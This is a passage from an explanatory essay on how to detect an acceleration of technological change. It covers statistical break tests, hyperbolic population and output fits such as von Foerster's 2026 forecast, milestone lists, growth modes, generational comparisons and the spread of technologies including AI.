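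Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve, but a few more months of data did count against their S-curve. METR's chart ran until May 2026 and still showed exponential growth, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The S-curve's ceiling is roughly twice the June 2025 level, and a quantity that doubles every seven months would have passed that by January 2026. Ge and colleagues also have a more complex model, in which a system's basic abilities and its reasoning each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the chart ended too early to test it.

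Sandberg and colleagues think the best remedy is to understand the mechanism. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and we know this limit without looking at the case counts. The equivalent for a technology is a physical or economic limit worked out independently of its growth record. Without one, Sandberg and colleagues usually treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound.

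### Searching for a break at an unknown date

Economists call the two-period test a Chow test, after Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. It assumes that somebody chose the dividing year before seeing the data. If economists don't know when the change happened, they run the test for every possible date. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) describes this procedure for US trend growth.

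An analyst who tries many dividing years and picks the one with the largest result will often find a large result by luck. If growth was steady for sixty years and the analyst tries every dividing year from the tenth to the fiftieth, the largest result will pass the 1.96 limit roughly one time in three, not one time in twenty. *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review by Casini and Perron (2018), credits Richard Quandt with the idea of testing the largest result and Donald Andrews with the general theory of how large it must be. In the illustration, their approach raises the limit from 1.96 to a little under 3, and the difference needed for an 80% chance of detection from 1.45 to about 1.9 points. The hyperbolic path would then have only about an even chance of detection.

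People who pick a dividing year by looking at a graph are doing the same search informally. Someone who notices that growth seems to have changed in 1973, and then runs an ordinary test for a change in that year, has already checked the other years by eye.

Break tests are also slow to detect recent changes. Analysts exclude dates near either end of the record because they need enough data on both sides of a break to estimate a trend. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) leaves out the first and last tenth, which in a sixty-year record would mean not testing for breaks in the last six years. Even when a break is real, its date can be very uncertain. Casini and Perron report that when successive observations are correlated, one of the more reliable methods can give a confidence interval as long as the whole record, even for very large breaks.

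The tests do find some large historical changes. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) applied a new estimator to 284 quarters of US economic growth from 1947 to 2018 and put the break at the start of 1973, when many economists say productivity growth began to slow. Because economists already suspected that date, the result is more a check on the method than a discovery.

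A break test can also find a break where none occurred. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that with enough data, a break test will reject a straight line and report a date even if the true trend bends smoothly throughout. In that case the rate did change, but nothing special happened on the reported date. A test for smooth curvature is often the better choice here. In the illustration, if the growth rate rises in a straight line, regressing the yearly rate on time would need a difference of only about 1.25 points between the two averages to detect the change.

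### Start dates, repeated checks and revised data

Vera-Valdés asked whether global warming has sped up, which poses the same statistical problem as technology, with temperature in place of the logarithm of A. One group of researchers found no detectable recent surge in warming using data up to 2023, while another, with data up to 2024, reported acceleration with over 98% confidence.

He traces the disagreement to three choices: the year the record ends, the temperature dataset, and whether to remove the known effects of El Niño and the solar cycle. Acceleration first appears in records that end between 2022 and 2024, so a single extra year could change the result. Under his strictest procedure, three of the five main datasets show acceleration. When he left in the effects of El Niño and the solar cycle, none of the 2,160 tests detected acceleration after he corrected for repeated testing.

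That correction matters to anyone who plans to check a growth record every year, because an analyst who keeps testing until a result is significant at the 5% level will eventually report acceleration even when growth is steady. Vera-Valdés tested 432 overlapping records, each a month longer than the one before. Without a correction, three of the datasets seemed to show acceleration six to seven and a half years earlier than with one.

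The start date matters as well. When Vera-Valdés moved the start from 1970 to other dates between 1955 and 1980, the set of datasets with significant acceleration changed. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that the number of US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards. The patent record therefore shows slowing if it starts before 1860 and a steady pace if it starts in 1900. In the thirty-year comparison, one year 10 points below normal lowers its period's average by a third of a point. Moving the dividing line to put that year in the other period changes the difference between the averages by two-thirds of a point, nearly half the difference required by the test.

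Revisions to old data can distort the comparison between generations more than random noise does, mainly when the method changes partway through the record. If an agency starts counting improvements in quality halfway through, and this adds half a point a year to measured growth, the later generation will seem to have grown faster even if nothing else changed. A constant bias cancels out when the two generations are compared. Raising the estimate of the latest level by 1% adds a full point to the latest year's growth but only 0.03 points to the thirty-year average.

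Measures of AI are especially prone to such changes. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's time horizons from the same test results with a more flexible statistical model, which predicted held-out results better. Some horizons changed, mostly those between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the time horizon could therefore come from the scale rather than from faster improvement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises a related problem with an index that combines many AI benchmarks, or standard tests. As systems improve, the index's makers have to add harder benchmarks, and which ones they choose might affect the measured trend.

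### What shortens the wait

More generally, if each year's growth is independent of the others, an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average growth between two periods requires each period to last about 15.7 × (s/d)² years, where s is the yearly scatter and d is the true difference.

| Yearly scatter | Difference of 0.5 points | Difference of 1 point | Difference of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
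| 1 point | 63 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 2 points | 251 years | 63 years | 16 years |
| 4 points | 1,005 years | 251 years | 63 years |

Halving the scatter cuts the wait to a quarter, so a series with little scatter is much better than a long one. Analysts can also remove noise whose cause they know, as Vera-Valdés did with El Niño. For economic growth, this might mean adjusting for the business cycle, although each adjustment adds a choice that analysts can make after seeing the results.

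The size of the difference we can detect also depends on whether the noise lasts. In the illustration, a bad year lowers the level of A permanently. Measuring every month would not help, because the average growth rate over thirty years depends only on the first and last levels. Errors that affect only one measurement make differences less hard to detect. If A grew smoothly and each yearly measurement of its level had an independent error of 2%, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.46 points.

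Fast feedback makes an acceleration easier to detect because the growth rate changes sooner. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of AI capability and simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

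This speed came with many false alarms. The method estimates the date of the break from the data, and it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contained none. In the real record it found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right given the error rate.

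A change is easier to detect in several series than in one, especially if their errors are independent. Four independent series with the same underlying change would halve the standard error in the illustration and reduce the difference needed from 1.45 to 0.72 points. Casini and Perron also report large gains in precision from estimating breaks in several series together. But recessions and wars hit many countries at once. If the noise in any two series has a correlation of 0.5, four series reduce the required difference only to 1.14 points, and adding more series cannot bring it below 1.02.

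A second kind of series can help explain an acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that before attributing faster AI progress to AI-driven research, people should check whether progress on AI research benchmarks has also sped up and whether companies suddenly began using more computing power.

The easiest way to shorten the wait is to write the prediction down beforehand. A forecaster who commits to acceleration and a fixed dividing year can use a one-sided test, which lowers the required difference from 1.45 to 1.28 points and gives the hyperbolic path an 89% chance of detection. A useful prediction specifies the series and how to handle revisions to it, the start and end dates, any adjustments for noise, and the growth rate expected on each path. Vinge's forecast about computer hardware did not specify how much levelling off would count. A complete prediction also specifies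 how narrow the confidence interval must be to call the pace steady.

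## What records spanning thousands of years show

Detecting a change of pace takes decades of data, so a record that already covers thousands of years is appealing. Nobody has one for technology itself, so researchers have used world population, world output and lists of great events instead. Most have fitted one curve to the whole series.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the best-known fit of this kind in *Science*. They reasoned that fruit flies in a bottle compete with one another, so their growth slows as they multiply, whereas people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow at a faster rate. They therefore assumed that dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k), where N is population and a and k are constants. This is the power-law model with r = 1 + 1/k.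 Its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant and t* is the date at which population becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.990, which makes r almost exactly 2. The date t* was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

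The table compares the formula's value in the middle of each year with figures from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 580 million | 595 million |
| 1805 | 850 million | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

Population was still ahead of the formula in 1987, when the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found the same for 1994, about halfway between the year of the forecast and the date it predicted. IBTimes UK, however, reported that population began to fall behind around 1993.

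By then the population growth rate had been falling for thirty years. Our World in Data puts its peak at 2.3%, in 1963. The formula, in which population goes to infinity, required only 1.6% that year, so population was growing faster than the formula required just as its growth began to slow. From 1984 onwards, the formula required growth above 2.3%, and the actual rate never returned to that level. Anyone who compared only population size with the forecast would have noticed the failure a generation late.

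The date has passed, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, which mistakenly calls the model exponential. About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population is growing by 0.9% a year, or about 69 million people, and the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It took 122 years to grow from one billion to two, 47 years to reach four and another 48 to reach eight. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling should have taken about half as long as the one before.

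The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that von Foerster had misunderstood why the population was growing. More children were surviving, but people were not having many more than before. Death rates can only fall so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them live. Spears says population experts already knew this in 1960. Forecasters can work out this kind of limit from the causes of growth, before growth slows.

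### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that for most of history, population was as large as the available technology could feed, so population could rise only when technology improved. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is von Foerster's curve with k = 1.

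Kremer compared population with its growth rate from one million BC to 1990 and found that they rose together for most of that time. His theory also allows for the fall in population growth that began in the 1960s. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and better technology raises incomes instead of population. Population was a guide to technology only while food limited population growth, so the recent fall in growth is no evidence that technology has slowed.

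The more interesting test compared regions that lost their land links when seas rose at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If they all began with similar technology, the largest should have advanced fastest, since it had the most people to come up with ideas. By about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect the regions, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Estimates for Tasmania are too rough to rank it against Australia.

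This is better evidence for the mechanism than a close fit to world population, because it was a test the theory could more easily have failed. But it compares only five places, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain its rank.

Work by Bellina and colleagues shows that a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. They derive the same hyperbola by assuming that population growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, which is roughly proportional to N². This is hard to accept as an account of reproduction, because doubling a population only doubles the number of couples, and the possible partners each person never meets have no effect on births. Since explanations based on cooperation, ideas and pairs all lead to the same equation, we can't use the population record to choose between them.

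If Kremer is right about ideas, slower population growth also matters for the future. The United Nations projects that the world's population will be shrinking by 0.1% a year in 2100. The number of researchers could then keep growing only if a larger share of people did research or if machines did it too.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. The shocks push world output above or below its expected path, so the same starting point can lead to many futures. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

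Roodman also calculated how surprising each observation would have been to someone who knew only the earlier ones and believed the model. Growth after the Industrial Revolution was faster than that person would have expected, and growth in recent decades was slower. The recent slowness counts more against a forecast of 2047, since by the model growth should have been climbing steeply by now. Each shock in the model is independent of the last, so it can explain a long slow period only as repeated bad luck. Roodman took the result as a reason to doubt that growth is as stable as it looks, not as a literal prediction of infinity.

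### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Lists of milestones cover even more time than population records. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2024) returned to a list he had compiled some twenty years earlier from thirteen sources. Its 28 entries, each representing a cluster of events, run from the Big Bang through the first mammals, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

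In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used this list to plot the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. With both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. Milestones appeared to come faster and faster, and Kurzweil used this as part of his case for a coming singularity.

A graph of this kind nearly always gives that impression. The gap between one past milestone and the next cannot be longer than the time from the earlier one to the present. A list of about thirty events, spread from ten billion years ago to ten years ago, has only about three for each tenfold change in age, so most gaps cannot be much shorter either. The points are therefore almost bound to follow a line that ends at the present.

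Modis used the gaps between milestones to calculate what he calls complexity. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The shorter the gap after a milestone, therefore, the more complexity it added. This gives values for only the first 27 milestones, because nobody knows how long the gap after the 28th will be.

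He then fitted two curves, measuring time by each milestone's place in the list instead of its date. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped curve that a logistic's yearly gains follow as they rise, peak and fall. Both describe the past about equally well, except that the exponential is too high at the last point. Their forecasts are very different.

| Milestone | Date on the logistic fit | Date on the exponential fit |
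|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential fit has a singularity, although exponential curves normally don't. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the gaps after 2009 add up to about 12 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore have happened by about 2022. This is the Zeno condition that Ord derived for rounds of AI improvement.

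Modis judges that none of the five milestones in the last column has happened, and concludes that change is now at its maximum and about to decline. But someone who ranks modern AI with the internet would count at least one, and Modis himself suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields might together make up the milestone he expects in 2033.

The case for a decline also depends on very few points. Modis notes that the trend looks purely exponential until after the fall of Rome. The next gaps on his list are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and only the last departs from the exponential fit, which implies about 29 years. Modis dates the cluster that contains the internet to 1995, but engineers sent the first messages over its predecessor, the ARPANET, in 1969. If he had dated the cluster to 1975, the gap would have been 25 years, slightly shorter than the fit implies.

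### Old guesses and recent memories

People who compile such lists also remember recent events better than old ones. Suppose important events had always happened at a constant rate, but the chance of an event appearing on a list was inversely proportional to its age. An event a hundred years old would be ten times as likely to appear as one a thousand years old. The number of listed events per year would then follow a hyperbola that reached infinity on the day someone wrote the list.

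Real lists look much like this. Bellina and colleagues quote a fit to the milestones used by Modis and Kurzweil in which the rate of new milestones is 2.054/(2029 − t). At each milestone, the wait for the next is therefore about half the time left until 2029, a date roughly a generation after Modis drew up the list. A similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Modis used thirteen sources, which reduces the effect of any one person's taste, but all thirteen are retrospective and date from about the same time.

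Population estimates have no such bias towards memorable events, but the early ones are partly guesses. Modern estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 to 400 million people, so average growth from then until 1700 was between 0.02% and 0.07% a year. Von Foerster's formula gives only about 95 million for the year 1, which makes the later acceleration look smoother and longer than the modern figures do.

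The Edinburgh epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argues, in an essay summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), that a model's structure determines in advance which results it can give. In von Foerster's equation, any positive k makes population infinite at some date, so fitting it to a growing population could only estimate that date. The estimate is imprecise, since the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with k = 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

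Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were confident partly because the date seemed to be getting easier to predict. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they thought they could do so themselves to within about ten. These numbers are margins of error around 2026, although Bellina and colleagues retell them as waiting times, so that Charlemagne would have expected a singularity 300 years after his own time and Napoleon 30 years after his. The margins narrowed for eleven centuries and the forecast was still wrong, because such margins cover only the scatter of the data around the curve and hold only if the curve is right.

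The new fits by Bellina and colleagues are better evidence that the dates move. Using population data from 1000 to 2020, they put the singularity at 2084, with an error of only 0.6 years. That is 57 years later than the date predicted in 1960. Their method forces the curve through the 2020 population, and a hyperbola drawn through the latest population always becomes infinite in the future, however much growth has slowed. They calculate that the curve adds about 120 million people a year at today's population, but the actual increase averaged about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023.

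Bellina and colleagues get 2048 for world output, close to Roodman's median. An earlier estimate for output per person was 2005. The agreement with Roodman is weak support, since both fits use similar historical estimates and the same family of curves. Bellina and colleagues' curve also fits the present badly. It implies growth of about 7% in 2018 (2 divided by the 30 years left until 2048), while actual growth was around 3%. They report a good match because their check leaves out a factor of two.

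Bellina and colleagues' new date for the milestones, 2058, seems to be later than 2029 mostly because of a mistake. Modis counts the ages of his milestones back from 2000. Bellina and colleagues use nearly the same ages but count them back from 2020, which puts the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970 instead of in the 1950s. Counted from 2000, their date becomes about 2038, which doesn't differ detectably from 2029 because their margin of error is 18 years.

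### One curve or a series of steps

Growth could also have sped up in a few jumps, with long steady periods between them. The economic record since 1750 gives some reason to consider this. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, estimated growth in population and in consumption per person at four dates. The two rates add up to total consumption growth of 0.4% a year in 1750, 1.3% in 1825, 2.2% in 1905 and 3.4% in 1995.

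If growth followed a hyperbola, the inverse of the growth rate (1/g) would fall by the same amount each year. In Hanson's figures, it fell by about 2.3 a year between the first two dates, 0.4 between the next two and 0.2 between the last two. Growth sped up throughout, but it followed a hyperbola less and less closely. The estimate for 1750 is very crude and comes from two countries, while the one for 1995 covers more than a hundred. Leaving out 1750 weakens the pattern but does not remove it.

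In the 1998 essay, Hanson still expected growth to rise gradually and become very fast in roughly a century and a half. Two years later, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted two million years of world output with a few exponential modes, each taking over from the one before. In the version with three modes, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed. The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years. The actual economy grows more slowly than that because, in the fit, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.

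Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a similar jump, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, which is fair because it extrapolates from two transitions.

The two readings differ most in how much warning they imply. If the total economy is the sum of the old and new economies, the new one must double between six and seven times to grow from 1% of the total to half of it.

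| New mode | Doubling time | Time from 1% to half of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 6,000 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 42 years |
| A possible next mode | 16 days | 3.5 months |

Comparing any two human generations in the farming era would have shown the same slow growth and no hint of industry. The hypothetical next growth mode would be just as hard to see. Seven months before it made up half the economy, it would make up 0.01% and add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide. If growth instead followed a hyperbola with r = 2, there would be fifty years of warning when growth was 2% a year.

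Real transitions can be slower than this simple sum. In Hanson's fit, farming replaced hunting, but industry worked alongside farming and needed it, which made the industrial transition smoother. His 1998 essay gives a general reason to expect such smoothing. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but it took years to train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them, which limited how much computers could add to the economy. A new mode that depended on slow parts of the old one would show up in growth statistics years earlier than one that could do without them.

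Estimates of economic growth from the year 1 to 1700 are too uncertain to show whether it rose gradually, as the smooth curve implies, or held steady at about 0.08% a year, as Hanson's farming mode implies. The growth rate of the whole economy is a useful warning of acceleration if growth follows the curve, but if growth moves in steps, the warning would have to come from some small part of the economy that doubles much faster than the rest and depends less and less on it.

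## Comparing one human generation with the next

Population records and lists of milestones measure technology only indirectly. A more direct method is to compare how much people's lives and work changed in successive periods of equal length. If technological change is accelerating, every period should bring more change than the one before.

### Two sleepers and a grandmother

In *You Call this Progress?*, a 2015 post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy imagined one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first sleeper has never seen a car, an aircraft, a radio, a television, an electric cooker or an atomic bomb. The second wakes to mobile phones, computers and satellite navigation, but already knows telephones and television and can guess roughly what most of the new devices do. Murphy thinks the first sleeper would obviously be more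 bewildered.

He also looked at how far people had travelled from the ground. Before powered flight, they could rise a few tens of metres without risking death. Within 66 years of the first aeroplane, they had reached the Moon, ten million times as far, a gain of roughly tenfold per decade. At that pace, astronauts would have been twice as far away as Pluto by 2015, but by then nobody had been to the Moon for over forty years. He found a similar result for energy, since engineers had already demonstrated solar, wind, geothermal and nuclear power before he was born in 1970.

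Murphy's verdict depends partly on applying different rules to different periods. He discounts computers, lasers and mobile phones because early versions existed before 1970. By that rule, much of what amazes the first sleeper also only refines older inventions, because the telephone and the electric power station both existed before 1885. If he dated each technology by when people began using it, the personal computer and the internet would count fully for the later period. Aircraft, radio and the atomic bomb belong to the earlier period under either rule, so Murphy may be right, but by a smaller margin than in his lists.

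In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared his grandmother's life with his own. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and in 1924 became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point to the information age and the birth-control pill, but thought that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all.

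Nordmann compares periods of unequal length, since the grandmother lived about eighty years and he was 52 when he wrote. Readers also objected to his choice of examples. One had shared his impression until he listed what had changed people's lives since about 1957 and reached around a hundred entries. But that reader's list counts floppy discs, hard disks, CD-ROMs and DVD-ROMs separately. Splitting inventions this finely can make any period look inventive, so the length of a list doesn't measure change.

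### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar case with statistics. In *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique in American history. A cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, made it possible.

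No American household had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940, nearly all urban homes had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets, 73% had gas, 58% had central heating and 56% had refrigerators. The country had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million in 1930, or about nine for every ten households. More than half of men worked in farming in 1870. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 years over the century. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) adds that infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% after 1950, although official statistics put it near 3% in 1950.

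Gordon accepts that progress since 1970 has been dazzling in entertainment, communications and information technology, but Americans spent only about 7% of national income on these in 2014. Elsewhere he finds little change. The microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance since 1970 that he considers important, and cars do the same job as before, though more safely and comfortably.

Many of Gordon's indicators have ceilings. Once nearly every home has electricity, the share can hardly rise, so its growth would slow even if technology were accelerating. Gordon treats this as support for his argument that such gains can happen only once. But his household figures can show only that one set of problems has been solved. To show that technology as a whole has slowed, he also has to show that later inventions solved fewer or smaller problems.

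He offers Hurricane Sandy as evidence that they did. When the storm cut off electricity in and around New York in 2012, people lost lifts, subways, heating, refrigeration and petrol pumps, and soon their phones and laptops too. This shows how much people depend on the early inventions. But new technologies usually run on older ones, so taking away the oldest will always do the most damage, whatever the pace of later invention.

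### A fifth of the economy every thirty years

The economic historian Brad DeLong thinks the pace of technological change has been roughly constant since 1870. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, he estimates that in every thirty-year period, productivity rises by about 25% in four-fifths of the world economy and fivefold in the remaining fifth. The average doubles, because 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The fifth that changes most is different in each generation, though it partly overlaps with the previous one.

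The doubling comes from DeLong's index of the value of humanity's useful ideas. *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"*, The Overshoot's review of his 2022 book, describes the index as average real income multiplied by the square root of population. Since 1870 average income has risen about ninefold and population sixfold, so the index has risen about 22-fold (9 × √6). That is about 2% a year, or a doubling roughly every 34 years. DeLong gives 35 years in a passage quoted by Offsetting Behaviour (2022).

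The index grew much more slowly before 1870. In an interview excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Progress After 1870*, DeLong puts its growth between 1770 and 1870 at less than half a percent a year. He attributes the speed-up to industrial research laboratories, modern corporations and full globalisation, which all arrived around 1870. In his account, progress therefore accelerated greatly once and then kept a steady pace, much like Hanson's growth modes.

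The split into a fifth and four-fifths is less certain than the doubling. DeLong gives no sector-by-sector measurements for it, and he calls the text a draft that needs heavy revision. Other splits fit the doubling equally well, such as a tenth of the economy improving almost ninefold and the rest by 25%. One reader of the draft argued that the last thirty years had been more uneven than DeLong's figures imply, with computing improving far faster than 5% a year and transport hardly at all.

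DeLong chose the square root as a midpoint between two views he finds unreasonable: that extra people add nothing to the value of ideas, and that resources never limit them. With it, the index's growth rate equals income growth plus half of population growth. World population growth has fallen by 1.4 percentage points since its peak in 1963, which alone lowers the index's growth by 0.7 points. Income growth would have had to rise by 0.7 points to keep the index's growth constant.

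DeLong thinks the pace has recently faltered. *Slouching Tweetstorm* ends his "long twentieth century" in 2010 because the rich countries of the North Atlantic then failed to return to anything near their average growth rate since 1870. The Overshoot replies that people could have said the same in the 1930s and would have been wrong. A slow decade or so is weak evidence about a process that DeLong measures in generations.

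Gordon and DeLong disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both describe the recent upheaval as narrow, but DeLong thinks every upheaval since 1870 has been narrow (*Contra Marx, the Record Since 1870 Is Rotating Upheavals in Leading Sectors*, 2026), whereas Gordon thinks the earlier ones changed nearly everything at once. To settle this, economists would have to measure what share of the economy changed radically in each period, using the same definition throughout. Gordon's 7% can't be compared with DeLong's fifth, because Gordon's figure counts spending on electronics and leaves out the banks, shops and offices that electronics transformed.

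### Divorce, religion and jobs

If technology were changing life faster and faster, society might be changing faster too. Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley used American statistics to test whether it is in *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (2021). They grouped their indicators into seven categories: population; health; home, education and leisure; religion; work; wealth; and law and order. They left technology out and chose some indicators from a psychological scale that ranks events such as bereavement and divorce by how stressful they are.

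They concluded that society changed more in the early and middle twentieth century than between 1970 and 2020. The rate of population growth varied over three times as much between 1901 and 1950 as in the next fifty years, and the suicide rate more than twice as much. The mix of occupations has changed less than half as fast in recent years as it did in the 1900s and 1940s, when it changed fastest. The table shows some of their other indicators, including two that changed more in the later period.

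| Indicator | Earlier change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Average household size | 4.99 to 2.76 (1880–1980) | 2.76 to 2.63 (1980–2018) |
| Mothers' deaths per 100,000 births | 582 to 40 (1935–1956) | 40 to 7.1 (1956–1998) |
| Women's share of the labour force | 30% to 45% (1950–1990) | Slight rise since 1990 |
| White share of the population | About 90% throughout (1900–1950) | 90% to just over 70% (1950–2019) |
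| Acceptance of same-sex relations | Low teens (until about 1993) | 22% to 44% (1993–2012) |

The size of the slowdown depends on whether it is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Deaths of mothers per 100,000 births fell by 26 a year in the earlier period and by less than one a year in the later one, a difference of more than thirtyfold. In percentage terms, they fell by 12% a year and then by 4% a year, which is still a marked slowdown but only a threefold one.

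Kavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one country and that their overall verdict rests on judgement, because they found no sensible way to combine measures as different as divorce rates and life expectancy. Some of their measures also reflect turbulence more than progress. Two world wars, a depression and an influenza pandemic made the first half of the century volatile without making its technology advance faster. The study is better evidence against the common belief that social change is now unusually fast than for a slowdown in technology.

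### How fast inventions spread

Kurzweil's main evidence for acceleration in everyday life is that people take up inventions faster than they used to. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he counted the years until a quarter of Americans used each one: 35 for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the web.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. Kurzweil counts television from the 1920s, when it was still experimental. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* counts from its commercial launch and finds that it reached half of American homes in eight years. Radio went from 10% of households in 1925 to 68% a decade later. By contrast, home robots, fitness trackers, 3D printers and virtual-reality goggles were each in far fewer than half of homes when ITIF wrote. ITIF also notes that most Americans were poor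 when the telephone appeared, so it would have spread slowly however much they wanted it.

A list like Kurzweil's also selects for recent inventions that spread quickly. His book appeared in 2005, so an invention from 1991 could be on the list only if it had reached a quarter of Americans within 14 years, whereas the telephone had had 129 years to do so. Slower inventions from the 1990s were therefore left out. ITIF's list has the opposite fault, because ITIF picked products for their slow spread.

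*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

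Shrinking delays between invention and widespread use can make life change faster even if the pace of invention is constant. By Kurzweil's figures, a quarter of Americans had the telephone by 1911, 35 years after its invention in 1876, and the web by 1998, seven years after its invention in 1991. So inventions made over 115 years reached the public over 87 years, about a third faster than they were made. This boost is temporary because the delay can't fall below zero. Once it stops shrinking, daily life changes only as fast as people invent things.

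AI has spread quickly by most of these measures. The Pew Research Center found that 23% of American adults had used the chatbot ChatGPT by February 2024, and 34% by early 2025, so it passed a quarter of adults within about two and a half years of its release in November 2022. But trying a free website once is much easier than buying a telephone, and ChatGPT spread quickly partly because earlier inventions had already spread. People already had the internet, so they needed no new wires or devices.

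Firms have been slower to adopt AI. DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 9% of American firms had used AI to help produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% in December 2025. Part of this near doubling in about half a year probably reflects a broader survey question, so comparing answers to the same question is a better guide. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months, a rate of six points a year.

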